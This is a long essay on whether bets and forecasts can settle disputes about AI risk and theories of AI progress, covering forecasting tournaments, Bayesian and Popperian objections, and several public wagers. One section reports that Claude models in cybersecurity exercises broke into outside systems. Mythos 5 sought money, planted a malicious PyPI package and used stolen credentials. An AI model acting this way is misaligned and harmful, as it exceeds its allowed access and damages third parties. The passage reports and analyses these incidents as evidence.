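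The participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously, not because of the skeptics' arguments.

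Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", mostly questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change people's forecasts for 2100. The participants then made forecasts on the most promising ones. These are the group medians for five of them:

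| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk by 2100 if it happens / if not | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk by 2100 if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
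| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least a 5% chance | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves new mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The question about evaluators, which named the testing organization now called METR, did the most to narrow the disagreement between the groups. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a fairly typical pair they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk by 2100 at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If they did not, it would shrink to about 19 points. The organizers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that evaluators would find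 the abilities and calculated an expected gap of 21.5 points, so learning the answer should remove only about 5% of the disagreement.

Much of that 5% comes from the case in which AI does not show these abilities by 2030, which would make the concerned group slightly less worried. The skeptics would raise their estimate tenfold if AI did show them, but they thought this very unlikely. They also could not consistently expect to change their minds by much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because otherwise the average of their possible future estimates would exceed their present one.

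Judging by the row on mathematics, bets on AI's abilities are unlikely to settle the argument about its dangers. The skeptics thought success more likely than the concerned group did, and it would barely change either group's estimate of the risk. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

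Each group would learn most if people on its own side changed their minds. If the five safety researchers became less worried, the concerned group's estimate would fall sharply and the skeptics' would not change. It is sensible to use other people's judgment this way, but a bet on whether they will change their minds is a poor bet about AI, because it doesn't specify what evidence would persuade them.

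The 5% applies to one question at a time. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would respond to several surprising events together, which could have a larger effect. Eleven people on each side is also a small sample, and someone may still think of a better question. Scientists in adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't often report a clear change of mind either. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

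One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project suggested that people who expect a break with history have to offer a theory, while their opponents can point out that what they predict has never happened before. Another agreed but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the fact that the skeptics barely changed their views was therefore strong evidence against the case for AI risk. Both points are reasonable, but good forecasters mostly earn their reputations on questions that resolve within a couple of years, so their record is weaker evidence of how well they can forecast 2100.

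Later results have not favored either side. The skeptics came from an earlier tournament of 169 people, held in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions from that tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. The superforecasters had predicted that AI would win Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts had predicted 2030, both too late. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* discusses the questions that resolve in 2030, which should show whether the people who forecast well over five to eight years also hold different views about long-term risk.

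### Break-ins during safety tests

By 2026, some of the evidence about misbehaving AI came from real incidents. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during hacking exercises. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and published a fuller assessment.

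In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. When that failed, it found a free email service, and it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

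In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, favoring interpretations that let them continue. But it found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the exercises.

Two different theories of misalignment are consistent with this. The first is that AI does harm mostly because training rewards finishing the task, and that better training will gradually fix the problem. Its supporters can point out that the models never strayed from their assignments, and that in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models took severely harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The second is that capable AI tends to seek resources and resist control whatever its goal is. Its supporters can point to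 the search for money, the stolen credentials and the lack of warning from Anthropic's pre-release tests. They can also discount the newer models' improvement, because those models were in a simulation and said so before every harmful action.

The incidents could favor one side only if the two had stated different probabilities in advance. If both had given a 70% chance that some model would break into a real system by the end of 2026, the likelihood ratio for the break-ins would be one, however alarming they were. But if they had also forecast whether a model that broke in would try to hide it, the believer in faulty training might have said 10% and the believer in power-seeking 40%. Concealment would then have favored power-seeking by 4 to 1, while its absence favors faulty training by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1 (about 0.6 bits). The four incidents wouldn't provide four times as much evidence,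 because they involved related models and exercises from the same supplier.

Other forecasts could also have separated the theories. Someone who blames faulty training should expect models to stop once they clearly understand that they are harming real people, and to take only what the task requires, while someone who believes in power-seeking should expect some models to carry on anyway, or to collect money and access that are useless for the task. Mythos 5's behavior is still hard to classify, since it ignored a good deal of evidence and then stopped when the evidence became overwhelming. The incidents would not have resolved the forecasters' question about evaluators either, because that required AI to be able to replicate itself and evade shutdown as well as acquire resources.

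A bet on such an incident would also need a judge with access to the records. Anthropic holds the transcripts, and its interpretation changed within two months. If two people had bet on whether the company would blame its models' alignment or its operations, the winner could have depended on whether they settled in August or October. METR would be a better judge because Anthropic has agreed to let it investigate all four incidents independently, with access to the transcripts and employees.

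## Bayesian objections to betting on theories

Caplan's end-of-the-world bets revealed little about what Yudkowsky or Colbourn believed, because so much depended on interest rates and the risk of default. This is awkward for Bayesians, since two founders of their approach used bets to explain what a degree of belief is. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, wrote in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability* that the established way to measure how strongly someone believes something is to find the worst odds they would accept in a bet on it. He thought people bet all the time without calling it that, since anyone who walks to the station to catch a train is betting that it will run.

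In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined probability in terms of betting. Your probability for an event is the price you would name for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, knowing that an opponent will then decide whether you buy or sell it at that price. If you name a price above what you think the ticket is worth, the opponent can make you buy it.

Your prices also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose you would pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a model passes an exam by June, and 40 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. An opponent who sells you both collects $1.10 and pays back $1, so you lose ten cents whether or not the model passes. Ramsey noticed, and de Finetti proved, that an opponent can guarantee a loss for anyone whose prices break the rules of probability.

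This works well for exams and chess matches, but a Bayesian can accept all of it and still doubt that a bet is a good test of a theory.

### Waiting for a verdict

De Finetti wanted bets only on events that people could check, and people may never be able to check a general theory. A large enough program might one day show that scale is enough, but no failure would disprove it, because a believer could always ask for a larger program. The theory that a new design is needed has the opposite problem, since one successful scaled-up program could refute it but no number of failures would prove it. In a bet without a deadline, only the believer in scale could ever collect. A deadline would let either side win, but they would then be betting on an outcome by that date rather than on the theory.

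One solution is to let bettors sell their bets. Hanson proposed permanent markets in scientific claims in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), and a journal published the proposal as *Could gambling save science?* (1995). A bank takes $10 and issues two coupons, one that pays $10 if a claim is true and one that pays $10 if it is false. The bank risks nothing, because exactly one coupon will pay. If people trade the "true" coupon at $3.20, the price implies a 32% chance that the claim is true. Judges rule on the claim much later, when the evidence should be better, but traders can sell long before then.

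Hanson's main example is Alfred Wegener, the German meteorologist who published his theory of continental drift in 1915. His contemporaries called it impossible, and he died an outcast in 1930, three decades before geologists began to take it seriously. In Hanson's market, Wegener could have bet a small sum on his theory at odds of one to four, with a ruling due in a century. His critics would have had to accept a 20% chance that he was right or bet against him. Once most geologists agreed with Wegener, his children could have sold his betting coupons for nearly their full value, and the judges might never have had to meet.

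In Hanson's scheme, the judges' fee comes out of the coupons, which encourages traders to sell before the ruling. If the market is too small to cover the fee, the organizers hold a lottery. Suppose the market holds $10, the judge wants $5, and fees may take at most 10%. The organizers gamble the whole $10 on a one-in-five chance of $50. If they win, 10% of the $50 covers the judge's $5 fee. If they lose, every coupon is worthless, so nobody needs a ruling.

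The harder problem is that traders may have to wait decades for a small return. If Wegener had bought a coupon for a fifth of its face value and his children had sold it at full value fifty years later, they would have earned about 3.3% a year on top of whatever the bank earned by investing the stakes. That is the return on a winning bet, whereas someone who thought Wegener had a 30% chance of being right when the market price implied 20% could expect only about 0.8% a year extra. Hanson acknowledged that traders might therefore give up on slow questions, and suggested linking these questions to related ones that would resolve sooner. People who bet on benchmark scores are already trying to do that, with all the difficulties described so far.

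Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) declared Hanson's idea vindicated after traders did a very good job of predicting which of 21 social-science studies from *Nature* and *Science* would replicate. This is good evidence that traders can judge research, but researchers settled each question with a new experiment, so the result doesn't show how well a market would work if it had to wait decades for a verdict on a theory.

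*Prediction Markets for Science* (Simply Statistics, 2015) objects that most traders contribute only opinions about a hypothesis, whereas testing it requires an experiment. Hanson's answer is that a laboratory could pay for its experiments by trading on their results. In his example, a laboratory spends $300,000 on measuring the mass of the neutrino, quietly buys coupons, announces its result and makes $400,000. Most bets on AI are far too small for this. Alexander and Vitor, for example, staked $100, which is too little to justify training a model to win the bet.

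### Betting on what experts will believe

A simpler reply is to bet on the opinions of future experts. *Tricky Bets and Truth-Tracking Fields* begins with a question from a pub audience about what someone who thinks the wave function never collapses expects to see, if every interpretation of quantum mechanics predicts the same observations. The speaker answered that he expected that in twenty years a significantly larger share of physicists would reject collapse. He also suggested betting on future expert opinion about whether smarter-than-human AI is feasible, because a direct demonstration might overturn the economy and make the winnings pointless.

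This substitution assumes that the field tracks truth, meaning that its experts are more likely to move towards a theory if it is true than if it is false. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely they are to do so. Suppose physicists move towards the truth 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time. A shift towards the no-collapse view would then favor it by 4 to 1, or two bits. If they move towards the truth only 55% of the time, the shift would favor it by about 1.2 to 1, or 0.3 bits. At 50%, the bet would still pay one of the bettors, but the shift would not be evidence for either side.

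The essay's writer doubted that philosophy would pass this test within decades. As an example, he claimed that analytic philosophers defended theism more often in the 1970s than in the 1930s. A reader doubted physics as well. Very few specialists had believed that anything detectable happens at the horizon of a black hole until a few new papers made the idea popular. The reader expected its popularity to collapse again within five years. The writer suggested polling experts after 15, 20 and 25 years to smooth out such fashions. That would help, but another reader pointed out that the field must still converge on the truth faster than opinions normally fluctuate.

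Polling experts at the start is also important, because people tend to forget how many of their colleagues once believed a theory that they have since abandoned. The writer would have let experts recall, twenty years later, how common a view had been.

Opinion on whether scale is enough for AGI can change within months. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC puzzle contest, reported a "massive vibe shift" in the second half of 2024 away from the belief that ever larger language models would lead to AGI. ARC Prize had been arguing for new ideas, so it is not a neutral source. But if its report was right, a bet settled by majority opinion could have paid one side in June and the other in December.

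The most famous bet that depended on expert agreement was about consciousness. In a bar in Bremen in 1998, the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of fine wine that somebody would find a specific signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years (New Scientist, 2018). Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled* adds that the neural pattern had to be "clear". In practice this meant clear to the people who study consciousness, so Koch needed them to agree on the discovery as well as make it.

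ZME Science's *Philosopher outsmarts brain scientist in decades long consciousness bet* reports that everybody had forgotten the wager between Koch and Chalmers until the journalist Per Snaprud found a recording. In June 2023, at a conference in New York, Koch conceded that the pattern remained unclear. A reader of Leiter Reports (2023) quotes the account in *Science*, in which Koch handed Chalmers a bottle of 1978 Madeira on stage, with five red wines to follow.

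Koch was wrong about how quickly the field would agree, but the result is weak evidence about consciousness itself. Chalmers is best known for arguing that even a full account of brain activity would not explain why we have experiences. He could have kept this view even if Koch had found the pattern of brain activity that accompanies an experience. According to Scientific American, Koch changed his own theory in the decade after the bet, when he embraced integrated information theory, a model by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. This did not affect his bet, because any clear pattern would have won it, whichever theory it supported.

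Hanson warned in 1990 that the nature of consciousness might be a question on which opinions never converge. Koch's narrower question was a sensible attempt to avoid this, and it may have just needed more time. Nautilus' *Finding the neural correlates to consciousness is still a good bet* appeared a month after he paid, and someone could agree with the title while taking the result into account.

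### What the odds leave out

Even if a bet is judged perfectly, its odds give only a limit on what each bettor believes. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt stakes $5,000 against $25,000 from Marcus (not Gary Marcus) that a crash will happen by the end of 2026. Remmelt wins if revenue falls below set levels for at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia's data-center business. The break-even probability is 16.7%, so a bystander can infer that Remmelt thinks a crash is at least that likely and Marcus thinks it is at most that likely.

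They also stated their actual estimates of the chance of a crash, which were roughly 25% for Remmelt and 4% for Marcus. Marcus's 4% was mostly for accidents such as fraud at one of the companies. A crash would therefore favor Remmelt's view by about 6 to 1, or 2.6 bits, and no crash would favor Marcus's by about 1.3 to 1 (0.96/0.75), or 0.4 bits. As with Litt and Besiroglu, nobody could have calculated these ratios from the stakes.

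Even the limits assume that a dollar is worth the same to a bettor whoever wins. Ramsey recognized in 1926 that it might not be, and the problem is severe for bets on an AI boom. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager on whether US economic output per person will grow by at least 15% within a year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho.

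At these odds of four to one, a bettor on fast growth should break even at 20%. But suppose a dollar after an explosion of growth is worth w times as much to that bettor as a dollar without one. For each dollar risked, the bettor then breaks even when

p × 4w = 1 − p, or p = 1 / (1 + 4w)

| Value of a dollar if growth explodes, compared with a dollar if it doesn't | Break-even probability of explosive growth |
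|---|---|
| Twice as much | 11% |
| The same | 20% |
| Half as much | 33% |
| A quarter as much | 50% |

Someone who expects AI to take their job might be in the first row, because they would badly need the money. Someone with a lot of shares in AI companies might be in the third or fourth. If the worker bets on fast growth and the shareholder bets against it, both can be pleased with the deal even if both think fast growth has a 25% chance, because the worker has bought insurance from the shareholder. In Hanson's extreme case, few people would bet that technology will soon make everyone too rich to care about money, even if they believed it would.

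Ramsey's solution was to measure how much a person values the prizes before measuring their beliefs. He started with an event that the person doesn't care about in itself, such as a coin landing heads. If they prefer one of two prizes but don't mind which one they get for heads and which for tails, they must think heads is 50% likely. An experimenter can then use the coin to find a prize whose value to the person is halfway between two others, and repeat this to build a complete scale. The method is logically sound, but I know of no bet on AI in which anyone tried it, and explosive growth would change the value of nearly every prize on the scale.

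Small stakes reduce the problem with money and make reputation matter more. If winning a public argument is worth R dollars to a bettor and losing it costs R, someone who risks A to win B now breaks even at

(A + R) / (A + B + 2R)

Brundage risks $20,000 against Gary Marcus's $2,000, so counting only the money, he needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. If his reputation is worth another $20,000 either way, he needs only 40,000/62,000, or about 65%. As the reputational stake grows, the break-even probability approaches 50% whatever the cash stakes are. For a $100 bet between two people with large audiences, the stated odds may hardly matter.

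### An opponent who wants to bet

Ramsey also worried that offering someone a bet might change their opinion, as it often should. Hanson advised readers to decline a stranger's offer to bet on an odd subject, even if they can't see how they could lose, because the offer is information.

The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey generalized this in a 1982 paper, *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. Suppose Anna and Ben both give a model a 50% chance of passing an exam by June. Anna works for the company building it and sees an internal test that predicts the result correctly 80% of the time. She offers Ben an even-money bet that the model will pass. Ben knows she would make this offer only if the test had gone well, so he should raise his own estimate to 80% and refuse. Anna could offer better odds, but she would expect no gain at any odds Ben would accept.

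If Ben has private information too, each of them must consider what the other's willingness to bet reveals. Milgrom and Stokey showed that this reasoning rules out every bet from which both expect to gain, provided that the two bettors start with the same beliefs, agree on how to interpret any evidence, and reason correctly while knowing that the other does too. The bettors must also have no other reason to bet, such as insurance or enjoyment.

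People do bet, so at least one of the conditions must fail, and what a bet shows depends on which one. If two people bet because they started with different beliefs about whether scale is enough, the outcome may help to settle a real disagreement. If they bet for fun, or because one of them hasn't considered why the other is willing to bet, we learn less from the outcome. The same reasoning may partly explain why "The AI Bookie" got no response when its editors asked their colleagues for bets.

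Most of the bettors in earlier sections had seen roughly the same evidence and argued about it in public, so inside knowledge is probably not the main reason they bet. Brundage is a possible exception, since he had left OpenAI only two months before he bet with Marcus, who could reasonably have wondered what he had seen there. But the bet runs for three years, and an early look at one or two models would have been of limited help in predicting Oscar-caliber screenplays at the end of 2027.

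De Finetti eventually came to prefer a method that doesn't need an opponent. Under a scoring rule, a forecaster states a probability p and pays a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 30% and says so expects a penalty of

0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

Under the Brier score, forecasters who believe an event has a 30% chance expect a penalty of 0.21 if they report 30%, and 0.25 if they report 10% or 50%. They therefore do best by reporting what they believe, and nobody has to take the other side. Christiano and Yudkowsky scored their Olympiad bet in bits, which also favors honest reports. Their forecasts of 8% and 16%, with no money on them, are better evidence of what they believed than Brundage's $20,000 bet is of what he believes.

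### Deep learning against program synthesis

Even if we know exactly what two people believe about an outcome, we cannot calculate the likelihood ratio without the probability of the outcome under each theory. A broad theory does not specify this probability, so two people who believe the theory may give very different numbers.

Tamay Besiroglu's bet with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, illustrates the difficulty. Manifold listed it in early 2025 as "Deep Learning vs Program Synthesis", with an 87% chance that Besiroglu would win. Deep learning means adjusting the numbers inside a large neural network until it produces good answers. Program synthesis means searching for a program that turns given inputs into given outputs, such as one that solves all the worked examples in a puzzle. Knoop and Chollet (2024) argued in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*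 that deep learning was not enough for the ARC puzzles and that the solution would combine the two. The bet's detailed terms are hard to find, and its name doesn't settle which side should get the credit if a combination succeeds.

The leading systems are hard to classify:

| System | Why it might count as deep learning | Why it might count as program synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | It is a neural network trained to reason before answering | ARC Prize counts it as using program search |
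| Google's AlphaProof | A neural network proposes the steps of a proof | ARC Prize counts it too, and the system searches for a proof that a computer will accept |
| Jeremy Berman's ARC solver | A language model writes and revises the solutions | It evolves a "program" written in ordinary language |
| Cole and Osman's ARC solver | It trains a neural network further while solving the puzzles | Training may itself be a search for a program |

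ARC Prize used the term "refinement loops" for methods like Berman's and considered them the central theme of progress in 2025. In such a loop, a system repeatedly improves a program, using feedback on how well each version did. By contrast, Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, presented their solver as a reason not to give up on deep learning. *Deep learning as program synthesis* proposes that a neural network in training is already doing something like program synthesis, which would make the two labels overlap even more. If that hypothesis is right, Besiroglu and Knoop may have bet on two descriptions of the same process.

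Suppose two people agree on the chances that a benchmark will be solved first by a pure neural network (20%), solved first by a hybrid (60%), or not solved by the deadline (20%). One of them counts hybrids as deep learning and gives deep learning an 80% chance of winning. The other counts hybrids as program synthesis and gives deep learning a 20% chance. If they bet $100 at even odds on whether deep learning will win, each expects to gain $60, although their forecasts are identical. They will discover the misunderstanding when they have to decide who won.

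A similar wager, between the AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, is due on January 1, 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the wager's central claim, that a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the record on most language benchmarks. Traders soon asked whether Jamba, a hybrid of a transformer and another design, would count. One answer was that it would if the parts added to the transformer were not breakthroughs on their own. Another trader asked about mixtures of experts, in which only some parts of a network process each input. The reply, after a conversation with Rush, was that these count as long as the experts are transformers. On Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, traders asked similar questions about Mamba, Monarch Mixer and diffusion models.

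Manifold traders gave the transformer side a 64% chance, while 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) gave almost the same claim 98%. The two figures may come from different dates, so news could explain some of the difference, and thin trading could too. But uncertainty about what "Transformer-like" means probably also contributed.

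The same trouble arises outside AI. When Koch settled his bet with Chalmers, researchers had just announced results from tests of rival theories of consciousness, including global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available. A reader of Leiter Reports did not see why that theory would commit anyone to a particular location in the brain. If the reader is right, the location was an auxiliary assumption, and a wrong location would be evidence only against the theory and the assumption together.

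Bayesians have a good reply, which is to treat a broad theory as a collection of more definite versions. Suppose that half of the believers' confidence in "scale is enough" belongs to a fast version, which gives success by the deadline a 90% chance, and half to a slow version, which gives it 20%. The theory as a whole then gives success a 55% chance. If the rival theory gives it 30% and the program fails, the result favors the rival by

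0.70 / 0.45 ≈ 1.6 to 1

But it favors the slow version of "scale is enough" over the fast one by 0.80/0.10, or 8 to 1. Believers who lose a bet of this kind should mostly move from one version of their theory to another, which isn't cheating. Alexander, for example, was wrong about how many months compositionality would take, but his main idea survived.

This makes the bettor's choices visible, but they are still personal. Somebody who put 90% of their confidence in the fast version would have to give up much more of it after the same failure. The remedy is to ask believers to write down the versions and their weights before the result, so that they cannot move their confidence to the slow version afterwards.

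### How many bets would be enough?

Even with agreed probabilities, a single result usually isn't worth much, as Christiano acknowledged about his Olympiad bet. A series of bets could do much better. If one theory makes each of seven independent outcomes twice as probable as its rival does, and all seven happen, the odds between the theories change by a factor of

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 128

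A bystander who started at even odds would now be more than 99% sure. Six outcomes would give only 64 to 1.

Seven straight successes are unlikely, though, even if the better theory is true. If it gives each outcome an 80% chance and its rival gives 40%, all seven will happen only about 21% of the time. Each failure reduces the evidence for the better theory by about 1.6 bits, because it gave failure a 20% chance and its rival gave 60%. On average, the evidence for a true theory would grow by about 0.48 bits per bet, so a bystander should expect to need about fourteen bets to reach 100 to 1.

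The outcomes must also be independent. Suppose seven benchmarks all depend on whether the next few years are good for the leading companies. An optimistic theory gives good years an 80% chance, and its rival gives them 40%. A model has a 90% chance of passing each benchmark in good years and a 10% chance in bad years. The first success then favors the optimistic theory by 0.74/0.42, or about 1.8 to 1. Somebody who treated the benchmarks as independent would raise this ratio to the seventh power and conclude that seven successes favor the theory by 53 to 1. The correct figure is 2 to 1, because the first success already makes good years likely and the other six together add less than a fifth of a bit of evidence.

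Starting beliefs matter too. The table shows what four people should believe after a run of independent one-bit successes for the same theory:

| Belief at the start | After 1 success | After 7 | After 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 99.2% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 18% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 2% | 56% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 11% | 94% |

After seven successes, one of them is nearly certain of the theory and another still thinks it is probably false, though neither has made a mistake. Hanson was optimistic about such cases, citing the standard result that ideal reasoners who see the same relevant evidence will eventually agree, unless one of them was completely certain at the start. The table supports him, but agreement may require more independent bets than anyone has made about AI.

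The result also assumes that people agree about how likely the evidence is under each theory. Suppose a believer in scale thinks a high exam score is twice as likely if the scale theory is true, while a skeptic thinks contamination makes it equally likely under both theories. A high score will then change only the believer's confidence in the theory. If the skeptic instead thinks a high score is slightly more likely under the rival theory, each one will push their views further apart.

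### Accepting a theory without betting on it

The philosopher Patrick Maher questioned whether a scientist's attitude to a theory is a matter of odds. His book *Betting on Theories* (1993) defends the Bayesian account of belief but also argues that scientists accept theories, and that accepting a theory is different from giving it a high probability. Maher defines acceptance as the state of mind a person expresses by sincerely asserting the theory. In his view, a rational person decides what to accept by weighing the chance of being right against how informative the theory would be if true.

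Suppose a researcher gives "scale is enough" a 40% chance and gives the much vaguer claim "AI models will keep improving" a 99% chance. She values accepting the first at 10 points if it is true, because it would explain so much, and the second at only 1 point. Accepting something false costs her 2 points. The expected values are

0.40 × 10 − 0.60 × 2 = 2.8 for "scale is enough"

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97 for "AI models will keep improving"

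On Maher's view, a researcher can sincerely assert a bold theory, and spend a career on it, while thinking it is more likely false than true. She might therefore be right both to accept that scale is enough and to refuse to bet on it at even money. The theory's informativeness is a reason to accept it, but a bet pays the same amount however informative the winning claim is. Her refusal would not show that she is insincere, although Caplan and others treat refusing to bet as a sign of insincerity.

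Maher's rule limits how long a researcher can keep accepting a theory that loses bets, so it need not become an excuse for never giving one up. If the researcher loses a bet that supplies one bit of evidence against "scale is enough", her probability falls from 40% to 25%, and the expected value of accepting it drops to 1.0, barely above that of the vague claim. A second such loss takes the probability to 14% and the expected value below zero, so she should stop accepting it.

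A weakness here is that the researcher chose the 10 points. A colleague who valued the same theory at 30 points would keep accepting it until its probability fell to about 9%. The two could agree on every probability, watch the same bets, and still rationally accept different theories. They would at least need to agree that the theory has a probability, which Karl Popper denied.

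## Fallibilist objections to betting on theories

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, thought that scientists guess at a solution to a problem and then look for mistakes in the guess, rather than deriving theories from observations. He called this view critical rationalism, and its supporters often call themselves fallibilists because they hold that any theory, however successful, may be wrong. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. Gary Marcus's complaint that five good pictures don't show a general ability has the same form. When a theory survived a severe test, Popper said that the test had corroborated it, by which he meant only that the theory had passed that test, not that it would pass the next one.

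David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, puts more weight on explanation. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that changing their details spoils them. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter mourns while her daughter is in the underworld. A storyteller could replace Demeter with another god who has a different grievance, and the myth would still account for winter. The modern explanation relies on the tilt of the Earth's axis, and changing the tilt would also change the predicted length of the days and the seasons in the other hemisphere. But an Athenian who believed the myth would still have won a bet each year that January would be cold.

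### Whether a theory can have odds

Fallibilists think it is confused to put odds on a theory, because a theory is an explanation and not an event. De Finetti would have agreed with this much, since he wanted bets only on events that people could check. Popper went further and argued that every universal theory has a probability of zero.

Popper's argument starts from the fact that a universal law covers an unlimited number of cases. If each case independently has a 99% chance of going as the law requires, the law has only a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, chance of holding in a thousand cases. That chance approaches zero as the number of cases grows. Popper welcomed this conclusion. A theory with more content can be wrong in more ways, so a scientist who wanted high probabilities would do best to claim very little.

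The standard reply is that the cases are not independent. Treating them as independent means that a thousand successes would tell us nothing about the next one, which a believer in the law denies. A Bayesian could instead start by giving the law itself a 10% chance and spreading the other 90% evenly over every possible success rate. If the law is false, n successes in a row then have a probability of 1/(n + 1), so the probability of the law after n successes is

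0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/(n + 1))

The probability rises to 53% after nine successes and 92% after ninety-nine. Popper's calculation therefore shows that people may give a theory a starting probability of zero, but not that they must. A fallibilist can still ask what justifies starting at 10%, and Bayesians don't agree on an answer.

Popper's argument also has an odd consequence for AI. "A new design is needed" is a universal claim, because it means that no version of present models, however large, will be good enough. If universal claims have zero probability, the denial of this one has a probability of one, and we should be certain that some large enough version will be good enough, which few fallibilists would accept.

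In 1983 Popper and the philosopher David Miller published a second argument, which allows a theory to start with a positive probability. Suppose a bystander gives "scale is enough" a 50% chance, and thinks a program has a 70% chance of success if the theory is true and 30% if it is false. Success raises the bystander's confidence in the theory to 70%. Popper and Miller would split the theory into two claims that together are equivalent to it, "scale is enough or the program succeeds" and "scale is enough or the program fails". Success makes the first claim certain, but lowers the probability of the second from 85% to 70%. They regarded the second claim as the part of the theory that goes beyond the evidence, and concluded that evidence never supports that part.

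The arithmetic is correct, but the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and others rejected the way they divided the theory. Someone who believes in scale and looks beyond one success wants to know whether a larger model will pass the next exam. That probability can easily rise, and people can bet on the result.

### Numbers without data

Vaden Masrani, who has done research on Bayesian methods in machine learning, makes a more practical objection in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, part of a written exchange with a Bayesian. He accepts probabilities that come from counting or simulation. But he objects when the philosopher Toby Ord starts from the view, which Ord attributes to experts in general, that AI has about an even chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying, as another expert, that the chance is 0.00001%. A heckler then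 shouts that it is a thousand times greater than one half, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. In Masrani's view, all three have only reported how confident they feel, and nobody has learned anything.

A scoring rule would at least distinguish Ord from the imaginary expert. If such AI arrived, the expert would do worse than Ord by

log₂(0.5 / 0.0000001) ≈ 22 bits,

and if it didn't, the expert would do better by only one bit. Anyone can make up 0.00001%, but it is a very expensive number to be wrong about. This reply works only if somebody eventually settles the score, however, and a century is a long time to wait. It doesn't help at all with a number for a theory that never comes due.

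Masrani's correspondent pointed to superforecasters, whose personal probabilities proved more accurate than those of intelligence analysts with classified information. Masrani replied that superforecasters succeed by looking for their own mistakes. One of the best, Tim Minto, revised his forecasts hundreds of times without using Bayes' theorem. Masrani may well be right about how they succeed, but researchers could discover who was good at correcting mistakes only because the forecasters had given probabilities that could score badly against what happened.

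The other main Bayesian reply is that people have to act before they know which theory is true. Scott Alexander illustrated this with a president who learns that a flying saucer will land within a day. The president has no model of how aliens behave, but would alert the military rather than the banana plantations. Alexander thinks this choice implies a judgment of probability. Masrani answers that the president would think of several options, criticize them, and act on whichever survived. The president would immediately reject alerting the plantations because it would accomplish nothing.

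Masrani also describes a friend who was deciding whether to quit his job. Comparing the expected value of staying with that of leaving would have missed the other options Masrani suggested, such as working part time or taking a leave of absence. AI companies should look for other options too. A company that isn't sure whether scale is enough can often run a cheap experiment before it builds a huge model.

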